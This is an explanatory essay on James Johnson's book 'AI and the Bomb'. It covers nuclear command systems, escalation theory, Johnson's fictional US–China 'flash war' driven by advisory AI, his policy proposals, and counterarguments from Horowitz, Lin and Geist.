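# James Johnson's "AI and the Bomb": how AI could lead to unintended nuclear war

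## The book and the theory it builds on

*AI and the Bomb* is a book by James Johnson about how artificial intelligence could change the risk of nuclear war. Oxford University Press published it in February 2023. Johnson directs strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, which says he advises bodies including the US Department of Defense and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. He spent 20 years in finance before becoming an academic, according to *OE in high places*, a profile by his old school, QE Barnet. He also wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2021) and *The AI Commander* (2024), both about AI and war.

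The book asks whether AI will make accidental nuclear war more likely and, if so, how governments might reduce the risk. Johnson thinks it will. He worries most about a conventional fight between two nuclear powers, in which faster weapons, bad information and mutual fear push leaders towards a nuclear decision that neither side wanted when the fighting started. He is much less concerned with a machine firing missiles on its own.

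The book opens with a story set in June 2025, then two years away, in which China and the United States fight a "flash war" over Taiwan. It lasts less than two hours and kills millions, and afterwards nobody on either side can explain what happened. Stratheia's *Book Review* attributes the war to blind trust in machines that make nuclear decisions by themselves. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) instead takes the story to show that AI can help cause a nuclear war without controlling any nuclear weapons. The second reading fits the rest of Johnson's work better, since he treats delegating decisions to machines as a matter of degree and focuses mostly on conventional weapons and information.

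Five chapters follow, and most draw on a journal article. Chapter 1, on strategic stability, uses the phrase "perfect storm", as does a 2020 article in *The Washington Quarterly*, "Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare: A Perfect Storm of Instability?". Chapter 2 is about deterrence, which Johnson had covered in "Deterrence in the age of artificial intelligence and autonomy" (2020). Chapter 3 contains much of the book's argument and deals with inadvertent escalation, the subject of "Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines" (2021). Chapter 4 describes an "AI-security dilemma", Johnson's name for the mistrust that grows when rivals race for a technology with both civilian and military uses. None of his earlier articles has that title, but the 2021 article on inadvertent escalation covers some of the same material. Chapter 5 draws on "'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age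 of artificial intelligence & autonomy" (2021) and returns to the Cold War worry that a third party could set off a nuclear war between two states. Another article, "Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines", examines nuclear command systems and the temptation to let software make judgments.

Johnson uses the word "AI" very broadly. In the inadvertent escalation article he calls it an umbrella term for applications that let machines emulate human abilities such as language, reasoning and learning. He separates "narrow" AI, algorithms that learn particular tasks from large sets of data, from a "general" AI with the range of a human brain. He also adds technologies that AI might enable or improve, including autonomous weapons, robotics, 3D printing and quantum computing. In the book, as Arms Control Today points out, the term is broader still and covers AI plus a set of technologies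 around it, among them cyberspace, space technology and GPS. A hacked radar or a very fast missile can be dangerous without any machine learning, so judging his argument means asking at each step how much of the danger comes from AI.

### Command systems and stability

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the chain of sensors, links, procedures and people that connects the detection of a missile launch to an order to fire back. Satellites and radars detect the launch. Ground facilities collect and interpret the warning data, then send the result to fixed and mobile command posts, which pass it to the leaders who decide how to respond. Landlines, satellite links and radio carry any order to the crews and bring status reports back.

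The chain has to meet two conflicting demands. Weapons must always be ready when a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never go off by accident or without authorization. Johnson discusses this "always-never" standard in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Anything that makes a weapon quicker to fire helps meet the first demand but may make accidental or unauthorized use more likely.

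Johnson recounts in the article on delegation that during the Cold War, long before modern AI, both superpowers automated parts of their early warning, targeting and command systems so that they could still retaliate after a first strike. In 1970, the United States launched the first satellite of its Defense Support Program, which watches for ballistic missiles and remains a core part of American early warning. Many systems and concepts from the 1960s are also still in use.

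This automation mostly handled detection, calculation and transmission, while people still made the decisions. The nearest thing to an exception is Perimeter, a Soviet system nicknamed "Dead Hand". By most accounts, it was designed to send a retaliatory order even if an attack had killed the leadership. The commander of Russia's strategic missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter exists and works, but its exact capabilities and the amount of human judgment left in it remain unknown.

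These systems have a record of computer errors, radar faults and human mistakes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack. One kind of mistake that recurs throughout Johnson's work is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. US Army investigators found that it was a factor when Patriot air-defence crews fired on friendly aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003.

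NC3 matters because nuclear deterrence depends on it. A state deters nuclear attack mainly through its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being hit. If both sides have that ability and trust it, neither gains by striking first. Strategists call the result strategic stability, meaning that no nuclear power feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis.

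Counterforce attacks put that condition at risk. They target an enemy's nuclear forces and the systems that command them, using nuclear or conventional weapons. (Attacks on cities are called "countervalue".) A state that expects a counterforce attack faces use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to fire its nuclear weapons early for fear that they will be destroyed or cut off from command. A missile that can't receive a launch order doesn't deter anyone, so an enemy can threaten a state's ability to strike back by hitting its radars and command posts, without destroying any warheads.

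### Deliberate, accidental, inadvertent, catalytic

Johnson takes his definition of escalation from the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The two sides need not agree on where the thresholds lie, and most of the problems the book describes come from such disagreements.

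**Deliberate escalation** happens when a state knowingly crosses a threshold to gain an advantage, send a signal or avoid defeat. A country losing a conventional war might set off one small nuclear weapon to shock its opponent into stopping.

**Accidental escalation** comes from a mistake or an unauthorised act. A submarine commander who fires without orders would be an example.

**Inadvertent escalation** occurs when one side takes a step it thinks is harmless, but the other side thinks it crosses a serious threshold. In Johnson's example, NATO reinforces Eastern Europe to deter Russia, but Russia interprets this as preparation for an attack.

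**Catalytic escalation** is escalation between two states set off by a third party. During the Cold War, people feared that a small nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. That never happened, but in his Modern War Institute essay Johnson describes a 2016 incident that hints at how something similar might begin. A news site falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry debunked the story, and the matter ended there.

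Johnson groups the accidental, inadvertent and catalytic kinds together as "unintentional", though the third party in a catalytic war may fully intend it. He also acknowledges that the categories overlap. Suppose a hacker from a third country breaks into a state's NC3 and leaves traces pointing to that state's main rival. The victim may take this for the first move of a nuclear attack and launch deliberately, acting on a false belief that an outsider planted. The book's publicity also uses "accidental nuclear war" loosely, since the book's central model is of inadvertent escalation, in which every weapon may do exactly what its operators instructed.

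### Kahn's ladder

The best-known model of escalation comes from Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a nuclear strategist at RAND. In *On Escalation* (1965), he set out a ladder of 44 rungs from a minor crisis to all-out war. Prospect describes the lowest three as diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations. Rungs 4 to 9 cover traditional crises, up to "dramatic military confrontations". Large conventional war is rung 12 and "barely nuclear war" is rung 15, which leaves almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons above it. By rung 38, the two sides have exchanged a range of counterforce attacks but may still not have set out to destroy each other's cities. The top rung is "spasm" war, in which a state fires everything it has.

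Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups, separated by thresholds where the character of the conflict changes. The Harvard Crimson (1965) counted six thresholds, which fits seven groups, but Johnson and Prospect both say there are seven. The early thresholds have names like "Don't Rock the Boat" and "Nuclear War is Unthinkable". Kahn cared most about the line between not using nuclear weapons and using them, which strategists call a firebreak. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he argues that once a war has begun, no other limit is so clear or so easy for both sides to understand. He also thought that two or three nuclear uses would badly weaken this limit.

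Kahn offered the ladder as a list of options, not a forecast, with many paths between a low-level crisis and all-out war and none of them inevitable. States can skip rungs or climb back down. A side with a marked advantage on some stretch of the ladder has what Kahn called "escalation dominance", and can force its opponent to choose between backing off and escalating into a worse situation.

This theory assumes that leaders choose to escalate. In *On Escalation*, Kahn considered accidental annihilation unlikely, but thought nations might choose to escalate to extinction, making a decision at every rung of the ladder. That assumption can be challenged. The historian Beatrice Heuser told Prospect that strategists have long expected each side to read the other's signals correctly, and that the Cold War record makes this very doubtful. Kahn knew of the problem and drew up a hypothetical Soviet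 ladder that differed from the American one. If the two sides are on different ladders, a state can cross its opponent's threshold while believing that it has stayed on the same rung.

### Posen's three causes

Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that ordinary land, sea and air warfare can lead to nuclear escalation without a mindless accident or a leader who prefers nuclear war. He made an early version of the case in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) and the full one in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), a book that Johnson dates to 1991. Posen names three causes, and Johnson later builds his account of AI on them.

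One is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who wrote the standard treatment of it, saw the fear of being exploited as central. The dilemma is worst when defensive and offensive weapons look alike. Missile defences protect their owner's cities, but a rival will see that they could also intercept the few missiles it had left after suffering a first strike. Posen extended the idea from peacetime to war. Two states already fighting have even less reason to trust each other's intentions, and each values its nuclear forces above almost anything else it owns.

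The fog of war, a phrase that goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, is the confusion and lack of information in combat. It makes a campaign harder for leaders to control, so their forces may do things they would have forbidden. It also makes an attack on the army harder to distinguish from an attack on the nuclear deterrent, and it increases the fear of a surprise strike. A government that has lost contact with several radar stations doesn't know whether it is seeing a limited air raid or the start of a strike on its nuclear forces.

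Posen's remaining cause is offensive doctrine. Armed forces often prefer plans that strike early and deep, as much because of how military organisations think as because of what politicians want. Such plans send aircraft and missiles towards radars, air defences and command posts, where conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment.

Posen tested the framework on the war that NATO and the Soviet Union might have fought in Europe in the 1980s. NATO aircraft heading for targets in the east would first have had to suppress Soviet air defences, which Moscow also relied on against nuclear bombers. In the northern seas, NATO ships hunting Soviet attack submarines would have been close to the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. Because that war never came, the evidence consists of force levels, war plans and models of combat, which can show that the pressures would have existed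 but not how a frightened government would have responded.

China offers a current example that doesn't depend on AI. If the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan and Chinese conventional missiles were hitting American ships and bases, the obvious American response would be to bomb the command centres that direct those missiles. American leaders would see this as a limited strike on a conventional target. But China mixes its conventional and nuclear missile forces, and some of the same centres and communications lines may serve both. Chinese officers would see their links to the nuclear force fail one after another, without knowing whether the Americans intended this or would stop there. If they concluded that a disarming attack had begun, they would have to consider using their nuclear weapons while they still could. The Pentagon first acknowledged this danger in its 2019 report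 on Chinese military power, according to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*, though the report gave American war planners no guidance on how to handle it.

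## Johnson's case that AI makes unintended nuclear war more likely

The book opens with a fictional "flash war" that contains most of Johnson's argument. *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2022), published the year before the book, presents a version timed to the minute. In it, China and the United States both use AI to interpret intelligence and suggest responses. As tension over Taiwan grows, Washington rushes out a prototype, the Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System (SPRS), before testing is finished. SPRS is meant to help with "non-lethal" work such as logistics, cyber operations and energy management. Beijing, afraid of falling behind, fields a similar Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS).

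At 6:30 a.m. on June 14, 2025, a Taiwanese coast guard boat hits and sinks a Chinese uncrewed vessel gathering intelligence in Taiwan's waters. Within twenty minutes, bots, false-flag operations and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio made with AI) have inflamed the incident beyond Beijing's control. By 7:15, hackers are breaking into American and Taiwanese military networks, and China's mobile nuclear launchers seem to be moving. SPRS rates this as a major threat and recommends a show of force. At 7:25, the White House authorises an autonomous bomber flight over the Taiwan Strait.

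SIAS then detects heavier traffic between the Pentagon and American commanders in the Pacific, and raises its estimate of the threat of an American first strike. At 7:45 it recommends hitting American bases, including Guam, with conventional weapons. Chinese military leaders agree five minutes later. At 7:55, 85 minutes after the collision, SPRS warns Washington that the attack is coming and recommends a limited nuclear strike to stop it. Millions die in the exchange that follows. Investigators can't reconstruct why it happened, because the designers can't explain the systems' reasoning and the users kept no proper logs.

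Reviewers disagree about how much the AI decides in this scenario. Abbas Hadir's review in Modern Diplomacy calls the war "AI-driven", and the reading in Stratheia that the AI decides alone contradicts Johnson's text. SPRS and SIAS only give advice. The White House authorises the bomber flight, Chinese commanders the strike on Guam, and political leaders in both capitals the nuclear exchange. Johnson's fictional investigators also note that neither side used "fully autonomous" weapons. A rule that only humans may launch nuclear weapons would therefore not have prevented this war.

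The last step of Johnson's story is the least explained. He doesn't show why an American president would agree, within minutes, to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. The explanation has to be that speed, misplaced trust and bad information have impaired everyone's judgment by then.

### Less time to back down

Crises often cool down because somebody has time to doubt a report, contact the other side or wait for more news. Johnson thinks faster military operations take away that time. In his article on inadvertent escalation, he describes spirals in which each side responds to the other's last move. If the moves come faster, leaders have fewer options for stopping the spiral, and the war can intensify or spread to new places before they understand what is happening.

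According to Johnson's article on delegation, operators at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, already have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack. Software that sorts the data faster could give leaders more time to think. But Johnson (2023) warns in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* that the same tools speed up the fighting, which uses up the time they save.

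Backing down also depends on signals, which are often mixed. A government may put its forces on alert to show that it will fight while still hoping that it won't have to. Johnson doubts that software built to pursue fixed goals could read such a signal correctly, especially the part that offers a way out. The software would also have to interpret the behaviour of the enemy's software. Even clear evidence that the other side wants to stop may arrive too late. In the flash war, SIAS reports new American activity ten minutes after the White House approves the bomber flight, and Johnson describes no contact between the two governments before the nuclear exchange.

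Johnson sees AI as only part of the reason for the speed. In the 2022 article, he writes that AI alone is unlikely to change the strategic balance, but he expects it to worsen the effects of other advanced weapons. Stratheia reports that he takes the same view in the book, treating AI as a product of a longer trend towards faster war.

### Trust in the machine

The leaders in the flash war could have ignored their software, but Johnson argues that automation bias kept them from doing so. He draws on psychological research in which people distrust an algorithm at first, rely on it more as it proves reliable, and eventually follow it even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Officers who have watched a system do well in war games may therefore trust it in a real crisis.

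That trust could be badly misplaced. There are almost no data on nuclear attacks, so engineers would have to train an early-warning system mostly on simulations. A good record in exercises would be weak evidence of how well the system would handle a real attack, or an unusual event that only looked like one.

Adding a human supervisor doesn't necessarily fix this. People tend to treat a machine that shares their task as a teammate, and people in teams make less effort when they think someone else is also checking, which psychologists call "social loafing". So an officer who is there to catch the software's mistakes tends to watch less closely because the software is also monitoring. Johnson adds that people may defer to a machine because its answers seem scientific, or because they fear it will outsmart them.

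One of Johnson's examples is VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War to warn its leaders of an American first strike. The data that went into it were often biased, and its results increased the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. VRYAN did this without machine learning, by making an existing fear look like the result of a calculation.

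Johnson argues that false certainty may be a bigger danger than biased output. Leaders who don't know what an enemy intends have a reason to be careful, but a confident forecast may lead them to take a risk that would otherwise have seemed too great.

### Delegation by degrees

Nuclear-armed states generally agree that machines should not make launch decisions. Johnson thinks this consensus is fragile and leaves out much of the problem. In a passage from the book quoted by Arms Control Today, he calls delegation "a continuum between the two extremes" of human judgment and machine autonomy. States choose a point on this continuum at every stage of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

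At a seminar described in NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence*, Johnson said that AI tools will influence every stage of decision-making whether or not a person is "in the loop". Software might select which satellite images an analyst sees, identify a truck as a missile launcher, estimate what the enemy intends and rank the possible responses. A president who then picks a response is still making a human decision, but software has shaped every option on the list.

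SPRS, for example, starts out helping with logistics and ends up recommending a nuclear strike, yet Johnson describes no moment when anyone decides to give it that role. The role of real tools could expand in a similar way. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed a program called RAID to predict enemy movements up to five hours ahead. In early tests between 2004 and 2008, it was faster and more accurate than human planners. RAID was built for ground combat, but Johnson argues that tactical and strategic uses can't be cleanly separated, since a forecast about a local battle can affect a decision about the whole war.

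He expects some states to delegate more than others. A government that fears a coup may want fewer people involved in its nuclear forces, and one that doubts its second-strike capability may want a faster response. He names North Korea, Pakistan and China as possible cases, though in 2020 he had found no unambiguous public evidence that China used AI in its NC3 or planned to do so soon.

A state might also automate retaliation to convince its enemies that any attack would bring a nuclear response. Kahn compared this kind of commitment to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, which only works if the other driver sees it. A government can't easily show a rival what its software will do, so it could lose its own freedom to back down without deterring anyone.

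### Conventional attacks that look like nuclear ones

Posen worried that conventional operations would threaten an enemy's nuclear forces by accident. Johnson thinks AI makes this more likely, because it could help conventional weapons find and reach targets that used to be safe. Mobile launchers and submarines survive mainly by hiding. If software can combine satellite images and other sensor data quickly enough to track them, conventional missiles could destroy them. A drone flight that one side considers routine surveillance could then look to the other side like preparation for a disarming strike.

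This can happen even if the tracking doesn't work, as long as the owner of the missiles believes it does. Johnson says Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. He compares their worries to Soviet fears about a "missile gap" with the United States. Chinese planners also put more weight on catching every real nuclear attack than on avoiding false alarms, while American planners generally do the opposite. A warning system built to Chinese priorities would be more likely to treat a conventional missile as a nuclear one.

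Cyberattacks create a similar problem. A government that finds malware in its early-warning network may not be able to tell whether the intruder wanted to steal information or disable the network. Even a program that can only spy may raise fears of a hidden "kill switch". If the same network serves conventional and nuclear forces, an attack meant to help win a conventional battle can put the government under pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

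Johnson uses prospect theory, from psychology, to explain why leaders might give in to that pressure. The theory holds that people tend to accept bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Chinese leaders who expected to lose Taiwan, or North Korean leaders who expected to lose power, might therefore gamble in ways that an American planner would think irrational.

These leaders would also have too much information, some of it false. Johnson notes in his Modern War Institute essay that the US Navy has reported being overwhelmed by data from its existing sensors. After a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir in 2019, doctored images and false stories spread on social media during an Indian election campaign and added to calls for retaliation against Pakistan. In 2017, American military personnel in South Korea received fake messages ordering them to evacuate. In 2018, people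 in Hawaii received a mistaken phone alert that a ballistic missile was on its way.

None of these incidents depended on advanced AI, so they mostly show that false information can cause alarm between or within nuclear powers. Johnson claims that AI makes it cheaper to produce, more convincing and easier to spread. A leader who responds with public threats may then find it humiliating to back down, even after learning that the story was false.

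Johnson says AI adds rungs to Kahn's ladder, blurs others and creates shortcuts up and down. Cyberattacks, drone swarms and deepfakes have no agreed place on the ladder, so each side may put them on a different rung. The sinking of an uncrewed vessel, for example, could count as minor property damage or as an attack on a country's armed forces. A conventional strike on nuclear command posts could be a shortcut to the top of the ladder, because it threatens a state's nuclear deterrent without crossing Kahn's firebreak between conventional and nuclear weapons.

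### The AI-security dilemma

States could avoid some of these dangers by testing their systems properly and keeping them away from sensitive decisions. Johnson uses the idea of an "AI-security dilemma" to explain why they may not. Arms Control Today identifies three features that make this dilemma worse than the ordinary security dilemma.

**Sudden breakthroughs.** A rival might gain a large advantage very quickly, so waiting feels dangerous. The US National Security Commission on AI warned that defending without AI against an enemy that uses it to act at machine speed is "an invitation to disaster". A government that believes this has a strong reason to field an AI system early, as both governments do in the flash war.

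AI may lead a state to see a threat in ordinary commercial products as well as in a rival's defensive weapons. Communication and navigation satellites, for example, produce huge amounts of data that could help an army find targets. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which draws private companies into military development, makes it even harder for outsiders to tell civilian technology from military technology.

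**Private firms outside state control.** Companies develop much of this technology for commercial reasons, and governments can't fully direct them. A state may therefore have to worry about what a foreign company will do, as well as what that company's government will do. The reviewer gives the example of Elon Musk, who changed how his Starlink satellite network operated in 2023, apparently in response to a Russian nuclear threat.

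Johnson also argues that the more an army depends on digital systems, the more it would lose if an enemy disabled them, and the more the enemy would gain by attacking them first. Each side can see this about the other, so both have an incentive to strike early.

### A war started by a third party

In 2016, a false report that Israel had threatened Pakistan led only to an angry tweet. In his Modern War Institute essay, Johnson imagines how a more skilful deception during a real crisis could start a catalytic war.

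In one scenario, a group attacks the networks of two nuclear rivals and makes each attack appear to come from the other rival. Each government blames the other. One of them strikes first to prevent the larger attack it now expects, and the other sees this strike as unprovoked. Johnson calls this a "double-sided" catalytic attack.

In another scenario, forgers flood social media and public intelligence-sharing sites with fake satellite images and location data that show one state's mobile nuclear launchers moving. The rival state can't check the evidence in time and attacks. In a third, hackers working for a government make a deepfake of another country's commanders planning a first strike, then leak it into the AI-assisted intelligence system of the country they want to provoke. Here AI both produces the forgery and helps the victim process it.

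These attacks require very different skills. Johnson accepts that hacking early-warning satellites or radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, though he expects AI to make it easier. Forgery is already feasible. In 2019, criminals used software that imitated an executive's voice to steal from a British energy firm. Johnson also admits that his scenarios could end peacefully if a government detects the forgery or reassures its rival through private channels. A catalytic war therefore requires both a convincing deception and a crisis so tense that nobody stops to check whether the information is real.

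### What Johnson would do

Johnson wants nuclear powers to ban or limit AI in nuclear command systems, in launch decisions and in autonomous nuclear-armed missiles. He also wants international law to prohibit attacks on NC3, and suggests working through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But in the Modern War Institute essay he says that a ban on cyberattacks against NC3 would do little to stop non-state groups or state-backed hackers, whom he worries about in a catalytic war.

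Johnson's technical proposals include better protection against hacking, stronger authentication codes, backup systems and training for operators. The most ambitious is to separate nuclear weapons and their command systems from conventional ones. He thinks this would probably rule out dual-use systems like those in the flash war. It would also deal with the danger Posen identified, with or without AI, but states would have to rebuild some of their most important military networks.

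Johnson recommends that nuclear powers hold regular talks on weapons and on digital threats such as deepfakes and disinformation, and that commercial AI developers take part. Arms control agreements could set different limits for each side, which could help when rivals have very different forces. AI might also help check compliance by searching satellite images of missile factories and test sites for signs of cheating, which would reduce the need for inspectors at sensitive facilities.

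Limits on AI itself are much harder to verify, because a satellite can photograph a missile factory but can't show what software a command centre is running. Johnson says any solution will have to be as much political as technical, because states would be promising to give up future advantages that nobody can yet describe.

### Later versions of the argument

Johnson returned to the flash war in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (2024). The paradox, associated with the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, is that nuclear weapons make all-out war so dangerous that rivals avoid it, but this may make them feel safer about starting smaller conflicts. On the common "red-line" reading, fear of nuclear war keeps those conflicts small. Johnson prefers a "brinkmanship" reading, in which states deliberately exploit the risk that a conflict will get out of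 hand, so even a small one can lead to nuclear war.

Johnson borrows a comparison from Jervis to explain why better technology may not help. Improving the brakes on a car doesn't make a game of chicken safer, because the drivers can go faster and frighten each other just as much. Johnson likewise expects leaders with better AI in their command systems to take greater risks.

The 2024 article moves the flash war to 2030 and lists its assumptions, including that both countries have put AI for strategic decisions into their NC3. Johnson says the scenario is meant to illustrate and test ideas rather than predict events. It can show how a war might happen, but it is weak support for one theory over another because Johnson chose the ending. He had acknowledged a year earlier that his arguments on nuclear brinkmanship were "mostly deductive" because there is so little evidence on nuclear escalation.

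Johnson (2025) changes the details again in a policy note, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, stretching the flash war to 48 hours and adding a second scenario, "Operation Island Freedom", which begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The AI on an American warship mistakes a group of Chinese reconnaissance drones for an attack and fires first. China's systems recommend a limited nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before the human operators fully understand the situation. This scenario is much closer to the war that Stratheia described, and here a strict requirement for human approval might prevent the disaster.

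## The case that the danger is overstated

Most published reviews of *AI and the Bomb* are favourable. Arms Control Today calls it the most important recent book about preventing nuclear war and has no serious complaint. It excuses Johnson's very broad use of "AI", pointing out that Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and other prominent writers use the term just as broadly. It suggests that other nuclear powers copy the "failsafe review" that the US Congress has ordered, in which the Pentagon looks for better safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised launches.

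Abbas Hadir also admires the book, but he says some readers will find it too bleak because Johnson ignores ways AI could improve security. That criticism goes too far, since Johnson does describe benefits. Hadir also says some of the book's conclusions lack precise evidence, and that criticism is fair.

The most serious objections come from people who write about the same dangers without discussing the book.

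### Militaries want weapons that work

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Michael Horowitz describes much the same risks as Johnson but asks why any government would let them happen. Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He thinks many pessimistic arguments assume that states will act against their obvious interests. Militaries want reliable weapons and full control over them, and leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis. An algorithm trained on poor data can fail without enemy interference, and Horowitz says worries about testing such systems are already slowing the American military's adoption of AI.

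This is a good objection to the flash war, in which Washington fields SPRS before testing is finished. Johnson can reply that governments cut corners when they fear falling behind, and Horowitz partly agrees. He thinks the risk is greatest when a military is enthusiastic enough to deploy an algorithm that still has serious safety problems. He also has to make an exception for Russia. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now known as Poseidon, that would carry a nuclear weapon. Outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment, but Horowitz rightly calls the Russian case "admittedly a large caveat", given the size of Russia's arsenal.

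Horowitz also thinks AI could give leaders more time. If software recognises a missile launch sooner, a president has longer to consider whether the warning is real and is less likely to make a snap judgment. Johnson replies that faster fighting will use up any time saved. His reply is less convincing for a missile attack, because a ballistic missile's flight time doesn't depend on the defender's software, so earlier detection gives the defender extra minutes. But a conventional crisis has no fixed length, and if both sides use AI to act faster, neither gains time to think. The flash war is a crisis of this kind, in which nobody fires a missile until near the end, after the leaders have made most of their mistakes.

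Horowitz is more optimistic than Johnson about the survival of nuclear forces. To destroy a country's mobile launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once across a large territory, send their locations to its own forces and hit them before they moved. The defender would be trying to hide them the whole time. Submarines are also hard to find and hit. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and sensors, and they can't easily communicate through water. Even watching the narrow passages that some submarines must use would take a huge number of sensors.

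He admits that this could change if technology advances faster than most experts expect. To show how much experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average respondent thought AI was about 45 years from doing mathematical research by itself. AI has progressed much faster than that. But better algorithms don't remove the physical limits on underwater communication, so Horowitz's argument about submarines has held up better than the forecasts.

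Horowitz's case is weakest on shared conventional and nuclear command systems, where Johnson's is strongest. Horowitz argues that nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war quickly, so a fast defeat needn't lead to nuclear use. But he acknowledges that shared command systems complicate this, because a purely conventional war could put nuclear forces at risk. Posen identified this problem, and Johnson thinks AI will make it worse. A general who insists on reliable, well-tested weapons can still use them to bomb a command post that turns out to have a nuclear role.

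### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz thinks optimists and pessimists could each be right at different times. He divides the adoption of a technology into three stages, based on the gap between how well people think it works and how well it does.

At first, hype leads to automation bias, or overconfidence in AI. Officers may trust a warning system too much, or leaders may take risks because they believe AI has located the enemy's weapons. Horowitz considers this stage the most dangerous for strategic stability.

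A trust gap arises when people trust a technology too little after disappointments or accidents, even as it improves. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who stuck with familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better designs were available. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

With enough experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do. Horowitz thinks training can speed this up, and his research with Lauren Kahn links automation bias to limited knowledge of AI.

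He presents this as a simplified model and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, skipped the hype. Nuclear warning may have trouble reaching the last stage. People learn how far to trust a weather forecast because they find out the next day whether it rained. Early-warning officers can learn from false alarms, but without real nuclear attacks they can't learn how often the system would miss one. Horowitz suggests that a little excess distrust might help guard against automation bias.

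Horowitz's main claim is that the risk a state will accept depends on its confidence in its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it could retaliate after an attack has little reason to put unreliable software into its nuclear forces. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may accept a less reliable system if it expects that system to speed up its response. He thinks this could explain why American officials have been cautious and why Russia has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also be tempted by such systems. He adds that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers could see automation as a way to rely on fewer of them.

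Horowitz's view is much closer to Johnson's than it first appears, since Johnson names some of the same countries and gives similar reasons. Unlike Johnson, Horowitz expects the danger to be concentrated in insecure states. But AI could also make states less secure. If better American surveillance leads China to believe that its launchers are no longer safe, China will have less confidence in its second strike and, by Horowitz's logic, will become more willing to take risks with AI.

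Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, also argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering a country's forces, doctrine and priorities. He thinks AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons in some settings. But he doubts that even highly intrusive inspections could verify treaty limits on AI, which is a serious problem for the bans that Johnson recommends. Another obstacle, according to Horowitz, is that states unsure they could retaliate after a nuclear first strike have the most reason to want automatic retaliation, so they may be the least willing to give it up.

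### Can AI find everything?

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if nuclear forces remain safe from a first strike. In a review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), Lin names Johnson among the analysts who hold the opposite view and quotes his claim that AI could make hunting for mobile nuclear weapons "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before".

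According to Lin, one of Geist's two reasons for thinking that more sensors and bigger computers won't solve the problem is that some of the data will be wrong. Sensors fail and enemies plant false information, so software needs a theory of which reports to ignore. It can't get that theory from the data alone, because any data used to build it might also be false. Geist told NPR, in an interview published by KBIA, that a bigger computer can't make up for missing knowledge.

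Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a computer must do to solve a problem. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could fit the same sensor readings. More readings rule some of them out, but the readings also have to be reconciled, and Geist argues that this work grows faster than the available computing power. A correct answer is useless if the launchers have moved before the computer finds it. Lin points out that this result applies to the worst cases. Typical cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. So the argument from bad data is stronger, because it applies however fast the computer is.

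The side hiding its forces can also respond. It knows those forces better than the attacker does, so it can simulate attacks to see which decoys and countermeasures work. Geist thinks AI would help the hider most. Lin compares this with earlier contests, such as the one between aircraft and radar, which air forces answered with jamming, reflective chaff and low-level flight.

Predictions that militaries will be able to see everything have a poor record. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force, General Ronald Fogelman, said that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That period is now over. Peter W. Singer's *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, describes how both sides used AI in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. American and Israeli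 forces hit many thousands of targets, yet Iranians were still trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones found them. An attacker that misses a launcher in a conventional war can try again the next day, but a country attempting a disarming nuclear strike would have to find almost all of its enemy's nuclear weapons the first time.

Geist gives good reasons to doubt that AI will make a successful first strike possible. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts him with writers who think a rival close to superintelligence could give a great power an opening for a disarming attack. Geist thinks AI may instead act as a "fog of war machine" and so allow deterrence to hold.

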